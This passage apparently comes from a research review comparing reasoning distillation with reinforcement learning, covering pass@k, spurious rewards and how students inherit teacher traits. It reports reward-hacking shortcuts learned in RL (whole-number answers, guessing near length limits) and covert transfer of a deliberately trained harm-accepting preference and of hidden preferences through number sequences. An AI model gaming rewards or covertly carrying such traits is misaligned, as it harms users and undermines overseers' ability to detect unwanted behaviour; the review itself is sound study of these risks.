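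They then trained copies of the original Qwen2.5-7B with SFT on the same problems, using solutions from Qwen3-14B (a stronger model), the GRPO-trained model, or a mixture of the two. At first, each training set had one correct solution per problem. Later sets had as many attempts as GRPO had used, about 138,000 in total. The table shows the average score on the 12 non-mathematical benchmarks, where the GRPO-trained model scored 43.8.

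| Source of the SFT text | One solution per problem | About 138,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% GRPO-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise better than reinforcement learning when it has a good mixture of data and the same number of attempts. Their evidence that it generalises better is weak. The difference between 44.4 and 43.8 is about one standard error, which includes only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Each model also comes from a single training run, and another run might have reversed the order. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and GRPO 42.5. The best mixture for that model was half and half, so the best proportion probably has to be found separately for each model.

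More importantly, the successful SFT runs depended on reinforcement learning. At least 90% of the text in the best run came from a model that GRPO had trained on the same problems, starting from the same base model. This is reasoning distillation in the usual sense, with an RL-trained copy of the student as the teacher, although Hou and colleagues prefer not to call it distillation, partly because they filter the data and test on other tasks. The result shows that a student can acquire reinforcement learning's advantage from text through the ordinary SFT loss, but not that developers could have skipped reinforcement learning.

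The run trained on Qwen3-14B's text is closest to ordinary distillation. With one solution per problem, it matched GRPO in mathematics (50.3 against 50.9) but was almost nine points behind on other tasks. Training on nearly nine times as much text narrowed the gap only to seven points. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the gap was 2.8 points. This supports the original claim more than the paper's title suggests, at least for one pass through a stronger model's solutions. Judging by Ren and colleagues' results, one pass may be too few. The scale is also modest. The student scored 13.9% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek's 7B student, which had a more specialised base model and far more traces, scored 55.5%.

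GRPO also learns from failed attempts, so Hou and colleagues included failures in the larger sets to match the total number of attempts GRPO learns from. About 98,600 of the 138,000 attempts, or 71%, ended in a wrong answer, and SFT trained the students to reproduce them. Adding these failed attempts still slightly improved the results.

This may be because most of the steps in the failed attempts were right. Qwen3-32B rated the intermediate reasoning correct or mostly correct in 91% of a sample of them, and an older model did so in 82%. Replacing about 10,000 failures with new correct solutions barely changed the average (43.4 instead of 43.7). Training on wrong final answers therefore seems to do student models little harm here, as in the experiments with damaged traces.

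Hou and colleagues also tested whether the larger sets helped simply by providing more training. They kept the amount of training roughly constant but used fewer distinct attempts, repeated several times. Models trained this way did worse on the non-mathematical benchmarks. Ren and colleagues found that repetition beat variety, but their variety came from more problems, each with one long trace, rather than from more solutions to the same problems, as in Hou and colleagues' experiment.

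### Scores below chance

Scores on two of the 12 benchmarks cast doubt on the size of all these differences. With one solution per problem, the student of Qwen3-14B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro and 0.8% on MMLU-Pro+, a variant of the same test. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should give about 10%.

Random guessing would score higher than this. The most likely explanation is that the scoring program could not find an answer in most responses. The GRPO prompts required a boxed final answer, as is usual in mathematics, and a student that keeps boxing its answers may fail a test that looks for an option letter in another format. The program would also find no answer if a length limit cut responses off early. Ren and colleagues' 14B model rose to 74.4% on MMLU-Pro after distillation on mathematics alone, so such training doesn't generally destroy the ability to answer these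 questions.

Hou and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, but their scores make it easy to leave out the two tests. The table leaves them out for the runs with one solution per problem.

| Model | All 12 benchmarks | Without MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| GRPO | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, GRPO-trained model's text | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70% GRPO-trained model, 30% Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 44.5 |
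| SFT, Qwen3-14B's text | 34.9 | 41.7 |

The gap between GRPO and ordinary distillation shrinks from almost nine points to three. The 70/30 mixture nearly matches GRPO with only one solution per problem. Some of the benefit of the larger sets might therefore come from better answer formatting. The average for the student of the GRPO-trained model rose by five points. It would have risen by 3.7 if the larger sets had only brought the two MMLU-Pro scores up to GRPO's level.

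GRPO's improvement also calls for caution, because four of the 12 benchmarks account for almost 90% of it: the two MMLU-Pro tests, BIG-Bench Hard and a planning test. The base model scored only 9.2% on MMLU-Pro and 10.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, so trouble with the required answer format may have hidden some of its ability. On the other eight benchmarks, GRPO gained an average of 1.7 points. Reinforcement learning on mathematics may well have improved general reasoning, but probably by less than the ten-point average gain across all 12 benchmarks.

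Other results look unstable too. On C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese, the students scored 47.8 with 30% Qwen3-14B text, 28.2 with 50%, and 52.9 with 70%. Changes in reasoning ability seem unlikely to explain this drop and recovery.

### Rare methods

Hou and colleagues think that more attempts help because they include more ways of solving problems. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each solution, which gave 138 methods, such as parity arguments and the pigeonhole principle. A few were very common and most were rare. Counting only methods that appeared at least 100 times, the GRPO-trained model's solutions covered 101 methods with one attempt per problem and 132 with eight.

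To test whether the rare methods matter, researchers trained one student model only on solutions that used common methods. On MMLU-Pro, it used rare methods in 455 responses and got 40 of them right. A student whose training included rare methods used them in 550 responses and got 108 right. Training on rare methods seems to have helped the second student use them well. But these counts don't show how much overall accuracy depends on rare methods, and MMLU-Pro is the benchmark with the most doubtful scoring.

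The paper also has a mathematical argument, based on a very simple one-layer model. Each question in it contains $K$ different clues, and each clue leads to its own correct answer. The test questions contain only one of the clues. For a given question, let $p_k$ be the share of the SFT data that uses answer $k$. Hou and colleagues prove that SFT almost always succeeds on clues with

$$p_k \geq \frac{1}{\log K}$$

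and is right at most half the time on clues with $p_k \leq 1/K$. If $K$ is 100, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%. Reinforcement learning succeeds on every clue, because it rewards all correct answers equally and so spreads the model's attention evenly.

This explains why SFT might neglect a rare method, but not why a larger dataset should help. A method used in 0.5% of solutions will make up about 0.5% of a sample of any size. A larger sample is more likely to include the method at all, but the theorem depends on the method's share. The proof also favors reinforcement learning by assuming that training can reward every correct answer in proportion to its probability, whereas GRPO can reinforce only the methods that appear in a handful of attempts.

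### Learning from the student's own text

The best text in Hou and colleagues' experiment came from a close relative of the student, even though Qwen3-14B is the stronger model. On-policy distillation goes further in this direction, because the student writes the text itself. The two kinds of distillation also penalise different mistakes. Ordinary SFT on a teacher's text minimises the forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher $\pi_T$ to the student $\pi_\theta$, apart from a constant:

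$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y \pi_T(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse divergence, in which the student's probabilities do the weighting:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_T(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose a teacher solves a problem with algebra 50% of the time and with geometry 49% of the time, and writes nonsense the other 1%. One student learns only algebra, while another uses both methods but often writes nonsense.

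| | Algebra | Geometry | Nonsense | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Student with one method | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Student with both methods | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.32 | 0.78 |

The first student almost never writes the responses that make up half of the teacher's output, so its forward divergence is much higher than the second student's. Its reverse divergence is lower, because the teacher might have written nearly everything it writes.

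The reverse divergence therefore seems safer for a small student that can't fully match its teacher, if the main goal is to avoid bad reasoning. But it also allows the student to drop methods. If rare methods are what carries over to new subjects, as Hou and colleagues believe, on-policy distillation could transfer less well than we would expect from its use of the student's own text. Their experiments can't settle this, because all their students learned from fixed text. A more direct test would use Qwen3-14B as the teacher for both kinds of distillation, on the same problems.

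Keeping the student close to the base model doesn't ensure transfer either. Lin and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to supervised fine-tuning. The penalty improved results when the instructions changed, but by less than varying the training prompts did, and it sometimes made the student worse at the original task and at harder versions of it.

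## Repeated sampling: whether students solve problems the base model could not

A model's average score can rise because it solves new problems, or because it more reliably solves problems it already solved occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two by giving a model hundreds of attempts at each problem and counting the problems it solves at least once. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RLVR mostly improved reliability, while a distilled student solved problems its base model did not. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) attribute the distillation result to new knowledge rather than new reasoning, although their experiment doesn't fully separate the two.

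### What pass@k measures

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ in one attempt, it solves it at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers take $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate pass@k for the problem as

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked from the $n$ are all wrong. Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and $k$ is 5. Of the 252 possible sets of five samples, 56 contain no correct one, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The simpler formula, using the observed success rate of 20%, gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. That formula's estimate is too low on average, while the estimator above is unbiased. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

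The ranking of two models can reverse as $k$ grows. In a hypothetical example, model A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B solves each problem in 10% of attempts.

| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 6 | 50% | 47% |
| 7 | 50% | 52% |
| 20 | 50% | 88% |
| 50 | 50% | 99.5% |

Model A is far more useful to someone who wants one answer. But if training turned B into A, the model would lose the ability to solve half of the problems, even though the usual benchmark score would rise fivefold.

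### Base models overtake their RLVR versions

Yue and colleagues report a milder version of this for RLVR. In mathematics, they compared base models with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew up to 1,024 samples per problem from GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. They also tested models for programming and for questions about images.

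The RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models generally overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32B base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions. The table gives percentages for held-out Omni-MATH problems and for MATH-500.

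| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. The next 300 steps added three points to single-attempt accuracy on Omni-MATH but lowered pass@256 by more than four. This loss looks more like a result of training for too long than an inevitable effect of reinforcement learning, since all six algorithms tested on this model scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts on MATH-500.

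Yue and colleagues have much less evidence on distillation. They tested one student, DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, which solved a clearly larger share of problems than its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts. They conclude that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from the teacher.

### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can get a right answer by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer on 64% of the problems. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that looked guessable, it had one for five of six. The base models also overtook on programming tasks, where a guess will almost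 never pass the tests. So guessing probably doesn't explain the whole result, though six AIME problems is a small sample.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, propose a measure that takes reliability into account. Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. In the invented example, model A has a Cover@0.2 of 50% and model B has zero. Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of this measure over all levels of reliability:

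$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\; d\tau$$

As $k$ grows, the weight shifts toward reliability levels near zero. At $k$ = 256, about 92% of it falls on levels below 1%, so pass@256 barely measures whether a model solves a problem often.

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five kinds of mathematics problem and tested it on unfamiliar variations. The table below includes KL-Cov, a form of RLVR designed to keep a model's outputs varied.

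| Model | Average accuracy | Solved in at least 20% of attempts | Solved in at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

On one of the five, a set of probability questions, the model without RLVR was far ahead when given a very large number of attempts. Its lead came from problems it solved less than 2.5% of the time. The test answers in that set take only 30 different values, so the model is likely to get some right by chance.

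Low reliability doesn't prove that a model guessed, however, because it might find a valid but difficult argument once in a hundred attempts. Cover@τ doesn't check the reasoning either, but it is the better measure of what a user can depend on, while pass@k roughly indicates what further training could build on. Dragoi and colleagues tested no distilled students, so nobody has shown that the distilled 7B model still leads when a reliability threshold is applied, though its high single-attempt scores make that likely.

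### New knowledge or new reasoning

Kim and colleagues investigated why distillation expands the range of problems a model can solve when RLVR doesn't. They worked with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, and took 256 samples per problem. They define accuracy as average success in one attempt, and capability as success within many attempts. They treat a problem as one the model can't solve if none of the 256 samples is right, which puts the true success rate below about 1.2% with 95% confidence.

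RLVR raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on MATH-500 from about 61% to 74%, while pass@256 went from 97.2% to 97.0%. The improvement came almost entirely from problems that the model already solved fairly often. One reason is that in GRPO, a problem has no influence on the update when every attempt in its training group fails. If a model solves a problem in 4 of 256 samples, all eight attempts in a group will fail 88% of the time. Easier problems in the same batch still change the model, and those changes may make a correct answer to the hard problem even less likely.

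RLVR still did more than repeat the base model's successes. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5B base model on its own correct answers, its test accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they fine-tuned it on the RLVR model's correct answers, it reached 74.2%, matching the RLVR model. They infer that RLVR produces good responses that were absent from the base model's output. That claim is too strong, because the base model might have produced the same responses rarely, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that RLVR only makes the base model's ordinary correct answers more frequent.

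Kim and colleagues compared three versions of the 1.5B model to separate the effect of a teacher's knowledge from that of its way of reasoning. The first was the base model, and the second was DeepSeek's distilled student, whose 800,000 training samples probably contained mathematics that the base model didn't know. Kim and colleagues trained the third themselves on the 7,500 MATH training problems, leaving out those that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. QwQ-32B wrote eight solutions to each remaining problem, and this model trained on up to four correct ones. Since the base model could already solve all these problems, they reasoned that the solutions could teach it new habits but no new knowledge.

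This third model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but its advantage over the base model disappeared as the number of attempts grew. DeepSeek's student kept its advantage. On AIME 2025 it solved 70.0% of the problems within 256 attempts. The base model solved 56.7% within 256 attempts and no more within 512.

The two students also differed on MATH-500 problems that the base model rarely solved. Of the 34 problems that the base model got right in 5 to 16 of its 256 attempts, 10 became harder for the model trained on familiar problems and none became harder for DeepSeek's student. Of the 18 that the base model got right 1 to 4 times, 7 dropped to zero for the model trained on familiar problems and 2 for DeepSeek's student. The second comparison is less reliable, because some of those problems would drop to zero if the base model were simply sampled again. If a model's true success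 rate is 1 in 256, there is a 37% chance that its next 256 samples contain no correct answer.

Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation lets a model solve new problems only when it brings new knowledge, and that otherwise it acts like RLVR. Their experiment supports a narrower claim. The base model solved 97.2% of the training problems at least once, so the filter removed only about 210 of the 7,500. The two students differ mainly in that DeepSeek's had at least 27 times as many samples, from a different teacher and a much wider range of problems. A better control would add the same number of traces on problems that the base model couldn't solve.

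The filter also separates problems by whether the student could already solve them, which doesn't establish whether the traces contain new knowledge. QwQ-32B may have solved a problem using a theorem the student had never applied, even though the student could solve that problem clumsily without it. And the trace for a problem the student couldn't solve may contain no new facts, only a longer search than the student would have completed.

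If Kim and colleagues are right, pass@256 is a poor test of whether students learn to reason. A higher score might only mean that a student has learned more mathematics. A student could also reason much better without its score changing. If it once found the right argument in 2% of its attempts and now finds it in 90%, it has learned something about which arguments to pursue. This fits the shuffled-trace experiments, in which students seemed to learn a procedure for using what they already knew.

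### Distillation from 920 traces

If distillation helps mainly by adding knowledge, a small set of traces shouldn't help much. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-32B base model on one R1 response to each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, including the roughly 15% of responses with wrong answers. Their 2025 preprint, *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, compares the fine-tuned model with three public models that other groups had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning alone.

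| | Distilled | DAPO | Open-Reasoner-Zero | SimpleRL | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 920 | 17,000 | 57,000 | 8,000 | None |
| AIME 2024, 1 attempt | 61.2 | 50.6 | 41.9 | 27.3 | 16.8 |
| AIME 2024, 8 attempts | 82.7 | 71.3 | 65.9 | 48.7 | 46.9 |
| HMMT 2025, 1 attempt | 34.6 | 13.8 | 20.9 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| HMMT 2025, 8 attempts | 65.0 | 28.3 | 38.3 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, 1 attempt | 60.0 | 48.7 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 34.9 |

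HMMT is another high-school mathematics competition. As in DeepSeek's own 32B comparison, the student benefited from a much larger model's training, so the number of problems understates the training behind its results. But 920 solutions can contain only a limited amount of new mathematics, and the gains are very large, which counts somewhat against Kim and colleagues' explanation. It doesn't refute their explanation, because eight attempts are too few to tell whether the base model could have solved the same problems in 256.

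Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to more flexible reasoning. The distilled model often wrote words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", which the base model and the RL-trained ones hardly used. By GPT-4o's count, it tried another approach or viewpoint about eight times per response on AIME 2024 and reflected on its own progress about as often, both far more often than the RL-trained models did. But its responses were also much longer, at about 14,000 tokens compared with 7,900 for DAPO. The extra length would raise both counts even if the habits were no more frequent per token.

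Blocking the student model from producing these words lowered its AIME 2024 score from 61.2% to 50.3%, about level with DAPO. The model still changed approach more than four times per response, sometimes by switching to Chinese. It had evidently learned more than a vocabulary, although the blocked words did help it.

The same paper describes shortcuts that reinforcement learning seems to have created. On one MATH-500 problem, DAPO derived the correct answer, 3/56, but then gave a whole number as its final answer. All the answers in its training data were whole numbers, which may be why it scored only 68.0% on MATH-500, slightly below the base model's 70.1%. Open-Reasoner-Zero sometimes stopped mid-sentence and guessed when its response approached the maximum length used in training. Both behaviors would have earned rewards during training, although neither is a mathematical skill.

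### Reinforcement learning that extends the boundary

Newer work has raised pass@256 with reinforcement learning. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a model in three rounds. In each round, they sample 256 solutions per training problem to identify problems at the edge of the model's ability. They then fine-tune the model on teacher traces for 20 problems, ten it rarely solves and ten just beyond its ability. Finally, they apply GRPO to problems selected to suit the model's current level.

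Across five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas with ordinary RLVR it fell by 0.5 points. Because the training also used teacher traces, the gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. The result is closer to that of the Stanford experiment in which 64 worked solutions made GRPO far more effective, and it probably has the same cause.

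The average for ordinary RLVR combines very different results across models. By the paper's figures, it raised pass@256 by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by about 15 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR also beat the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks. Whether reinforcement learning extends or narrows the range of problems a model can solve therefore seems to depend heavily on the model. Cai and colleagues also cite ProRL, a 2025 study in which longer and carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended that range.

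Some of the starting scores are too low to be credible measures of ability. One of the five models, an 8B student that DeepSeek distilled from a later version of R1, starts at 15.2% on MATH-500, where DeepSeek's older 1.5B student scored 83.9%. As with Hou and colleagues' below-chance scores, the cause may be cut-off responses or answer-format problems, and fixing these could account for part of the improvement.

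### Improvement from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives reason for caution about every RLVR baseline in this literature. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained using GRPO with random rewards, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding the model for matching a wrong answer raised the score by 24.1 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment, random rewards again helped this model, but they did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse.

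According to *Spurious Rewards*, GRPO's clipping keeps random rewards from cancelling out over many attempts, as they otherwise should. Suppose clipping limits each change in a token's probability to 20% of its current value. A token with a probability of 10% can rise to 12% or fall to 8%. A token with a probability of 90% can fall to 72%, but its upper limit would be 108%, which is impossible to reach, so clipping doesn't limit its increases. Over many updates, this favours whatever the model already tends to write.

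Qwen2.5-Math-7B often works through problems in program code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of its answers that did this rose from about 65% to over 90% when it was trained with spurious rewards, and using code was associated with higher accuracy.

Other researchers dispute the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* points to test problems that Qwen may have seen in pre-training, and found that the official chat format lowers the base models' starting scores, which makes any later gain look larger. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied a model's output is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave two versions of OLMo-2, only five billion training tokens apart, the same responses and random rewards, and got different outcomes, so the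 effect can't depend only on which responses were rewarded. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, treats the question as open and notes that the gains largely disappear on AIME 2025.

Whichever explanation is right, about three-quarters of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from RLVR on MATH-500 didn't require informative rewards. As described earlier, SFT on ten examples raised the same model's score by 27 points. Nearly any training seems to give this model a gain of about that size. A comparison of distillation and RLVR that starts from this model should therefore include one run with random rewards and another with a handful of examples, and count only what each method adds beyond those. Yue and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both relied mainly on Qwen models, though this problem affects pass@256 less than single-attempt accuracy because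 pass@256 changes so little.

### Traces that a small student can't follow

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Yuetai Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer often learn better from short traces, or from weaker teachers, than from a strong model's long reasoning. Boizard and colleagues' half-billion-parameter students likewise did worse after training on traces than on short responses. This tendency has exceptions, since DeepSeek's 1.5B student did well after training on several hundred thousand long traces. But a small student trained on only a few thousand may fail to reason well simply because it can't follow the examples, and its failure would then be weak evidence about distillation in general.

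Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, test for this before any distillation takes place. They show the student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and let it finish four times from each point. Prefix recovery is the share of the 12 continuations that reach the right answer:

$$R_s(y) = \frac{1}{3K}\sum_{f}\sum_{k=1}^{K} V\big(y_{1:\lfloor fT\rfloor} \oplus \hat{y}^{(k)}_{f,s}\big)$$

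Here $y$ is a solution of $T$ tokens, $f$ is the fraction shown, $\hat{y}$ is the continuation by student $s$, $K$ is 4, and $V$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A student that succeeds once when shown a quarter of the solution, twice when shown half and four times when shown three quarters has a recovery of 7/12, or 58%.

The test covered three Qwen3 models and used 1,000 solutions. Half of the solutions were "fragile", meaning that the smallest model had a low success rate on them, and half were "robust".

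| Student | All solutions | Fragile | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 71.0% | 48.0% | 94.0% |
| 1.7B | 85.5% | 72.5% | 98.4% |
| 4B | 91.9% | 84.8% | 99.1% |

For the smallest model, the gap between fragile and robust solutions fell from 66 points when the model was given a quarter of the solution to 23 points when it was given three-quarters. Much of the difficulty in the fragile solutions therefore came before the final quarter, and a student that gets past the difficult part can often finish.

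A student might ignore the opening and solve the problem its own way, so the measure doesn't isolate the ability to follow someone else's argument. Comparing each score with the student's success rate without the opening would help. Li, Guo and colleagues report that the student's initial success rate and the length of the solution together explain about 60% of the variation in recovery, so much of that variation probably reflects how difficult the problems are for the student.

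They also trained students to match a teacher's full next-token probabilities, using reverse KL divergence on fixed solutions. Accuracy on olympiad problems rose by 4.3 points for the 0.6B model and 2.6 for the 1.7B model, stayed the same for the 4B model and fell by one point for the 8B model. They link the shrinking benefit to the larger models' better recovery. But they updated all the parameters of the two smaller models and used a lighter form of fine-tuning on the two larger ones, which could also explain why the larger models gained less.

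## Which teacher traits and shortcuts students inherit

A student may pick up its teacher's preferences, habits and shortcuts along with its skill. Comparing the student before and after distillation can't show that it did, because any further training may change a model's behavior. Suppose a student avoids harmful actions in 40% of test scenarios before distillation and in 30% afterward. It may have learned carelessness from its teacher, but training on a careful teacher's long mathematical traces might have had the same effect.

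A better experiment uses several teachers that differ in one trait, such as carefulness. The experimenters give them all the same questions, keep only the correct answers, and train a fresh copy of the same student on each teacher's answers. If the careful and careless teachers' students then behave differently by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the teachers.

### Opposed teachers, identical science questions

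Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, ran this experiment with two copies of Qwen3-32B. They trained both on 22 short scenarios that end at a decision, one copy to accept a risk of harm to people and the other to avoid it. Neither copy changed significantly in knowledge, instruction following or refusal of harmful requests. But the two copies differed on ManagerBench, a test that puts a model in charge of an operation and makes it choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people.

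The original model, its two opposed copies and a control version then worked through 16,364 science and technology questions step by step. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all four had answered correctly at least once. They trained students on the first correct responses from the original model and from each of the two copies. The training text contained no harmful requests and no refusals, and the students had different base models from the teachers. The table shows how often the teachers and two of the students avoided harm on ManagerBench.

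| Version of the teacher | Teacher itself | Student: Qwen2.5-7B | Student: Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting | 24.9% | 31.0% | 28.0% |
| Original | 50.6% | 45.6% | 44.7% |
| Harm-avoiding | 56.3% | 58.7% | 51.5% |

The students of the opposed teachers ended up 28 and 23 points apart, not much less than the teachers' 31-point gap. This difference would not have shown up on an ordinary benchmark. On held-out science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.0% after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 57.9% after learning from the harm-accepting one.

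A third student, Ministral-8B, showed the same order. But when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with altered copies of a Mistral model as teachers, the effect was weaker, and the Granite students hardly differed. The trait was also narrow, since the choice of teacher had no consistent effect on two tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests.

Some of the inherited trait came from very few tokens. Tang and Yen gave both teachers the text up to each position in a response and checked whether they would write the same next token. The teachers disagreed at about 2% of positions, often on ordinary words such as "rather" or "hold". Leaving those positions out of the loss reduced the gap between students from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not help. For Qwen2.5-7B, though, nearly all the change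 was in the harm-avoiding teacher's student. The harm-accepting teacher's student stayed at about 31%, so this method would have done almost nothing to make it more careful.

Paraphrasing the responses with another model didn't remove the trait either, and it added the paraphrasing model's influence. Qwen2.5-7B became 14.5 points less harm-avoidant than before training when Ministral-8B paraphrased the original teacher's responses, and 18.6 points more harm-avoidant when Granite did. That 33-point difference is larger than the difference between students of the opposed teachers. A developer who paraphrases traces to hide or remove a teacher's habits may therefore replace them with the paraphraser's.

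Students also inherited the trait through on-policy distillation, where the teachers only scored text the students had written. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 28.4% of the time after training with the harm-accepting teacher's scores and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding teacher's. Training the ordinary students on human preferences after distillation raised harm avoidance, but the harm-accepting teacher's students still avoided harm less often than the original teacher's students.

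Students also inherit their teacher's style. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compares students that share a base model but learned from different teachers. Each student tended to reproduce its teacher's sentence patterns, even after the researchers removed obvious format markers.

Tang and Yen's result is strong evidence that a student can inherit unwanted traits from its teacher even when it learns from correct answers. But the trait they studied, a willingness to accept harm, is a preference rather than a way of solving problems, and they deliberately trained it into the teacher. Their result makes it more plausible that a reasoning shortcut could also pass to a student through correct traces, though they didn't test this.

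### Traits in number sequences

Tang and Yen's students learned from meaningful text, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues had described a student picking up its teacher's preference from sequences of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write the sequences. A student trained only on those numbers then named owls as its favourite animal more often. This worked when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

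Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose an explanation for why the base model matters. Telling a model to love cats has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. That vector makes the model mention cats and also slightly changes which digits it prefers. A student with the same base model can match those digits by learning a similar vector, which also gives it a preference for cats. A student with a different base model represents cats differently, so training on the same digits doesn't give it that preference.

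The effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it in students trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Transfer was strongest when the addition was neither very small nor very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the instructions that come before the user's question. One student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of responses before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of responses when these instructions were the same as in training, and in 12.9% when they were absent.

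Students pick up a teacher's traits much more readily when the two share a base model, but some transfer happens without one. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats generated a million number sequences. After training on them, students built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of their answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also reports transfer between models of different sizes, which can't have started from the same weights.

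Some skills can pass this way too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated instructions. They removed anything about letters or spelling, then trained a student, a copy of the original model, on 11,000 of the answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Its training data included no worked examples of counting letters, so it can't have learned the skill by following the teacher's reasoning.

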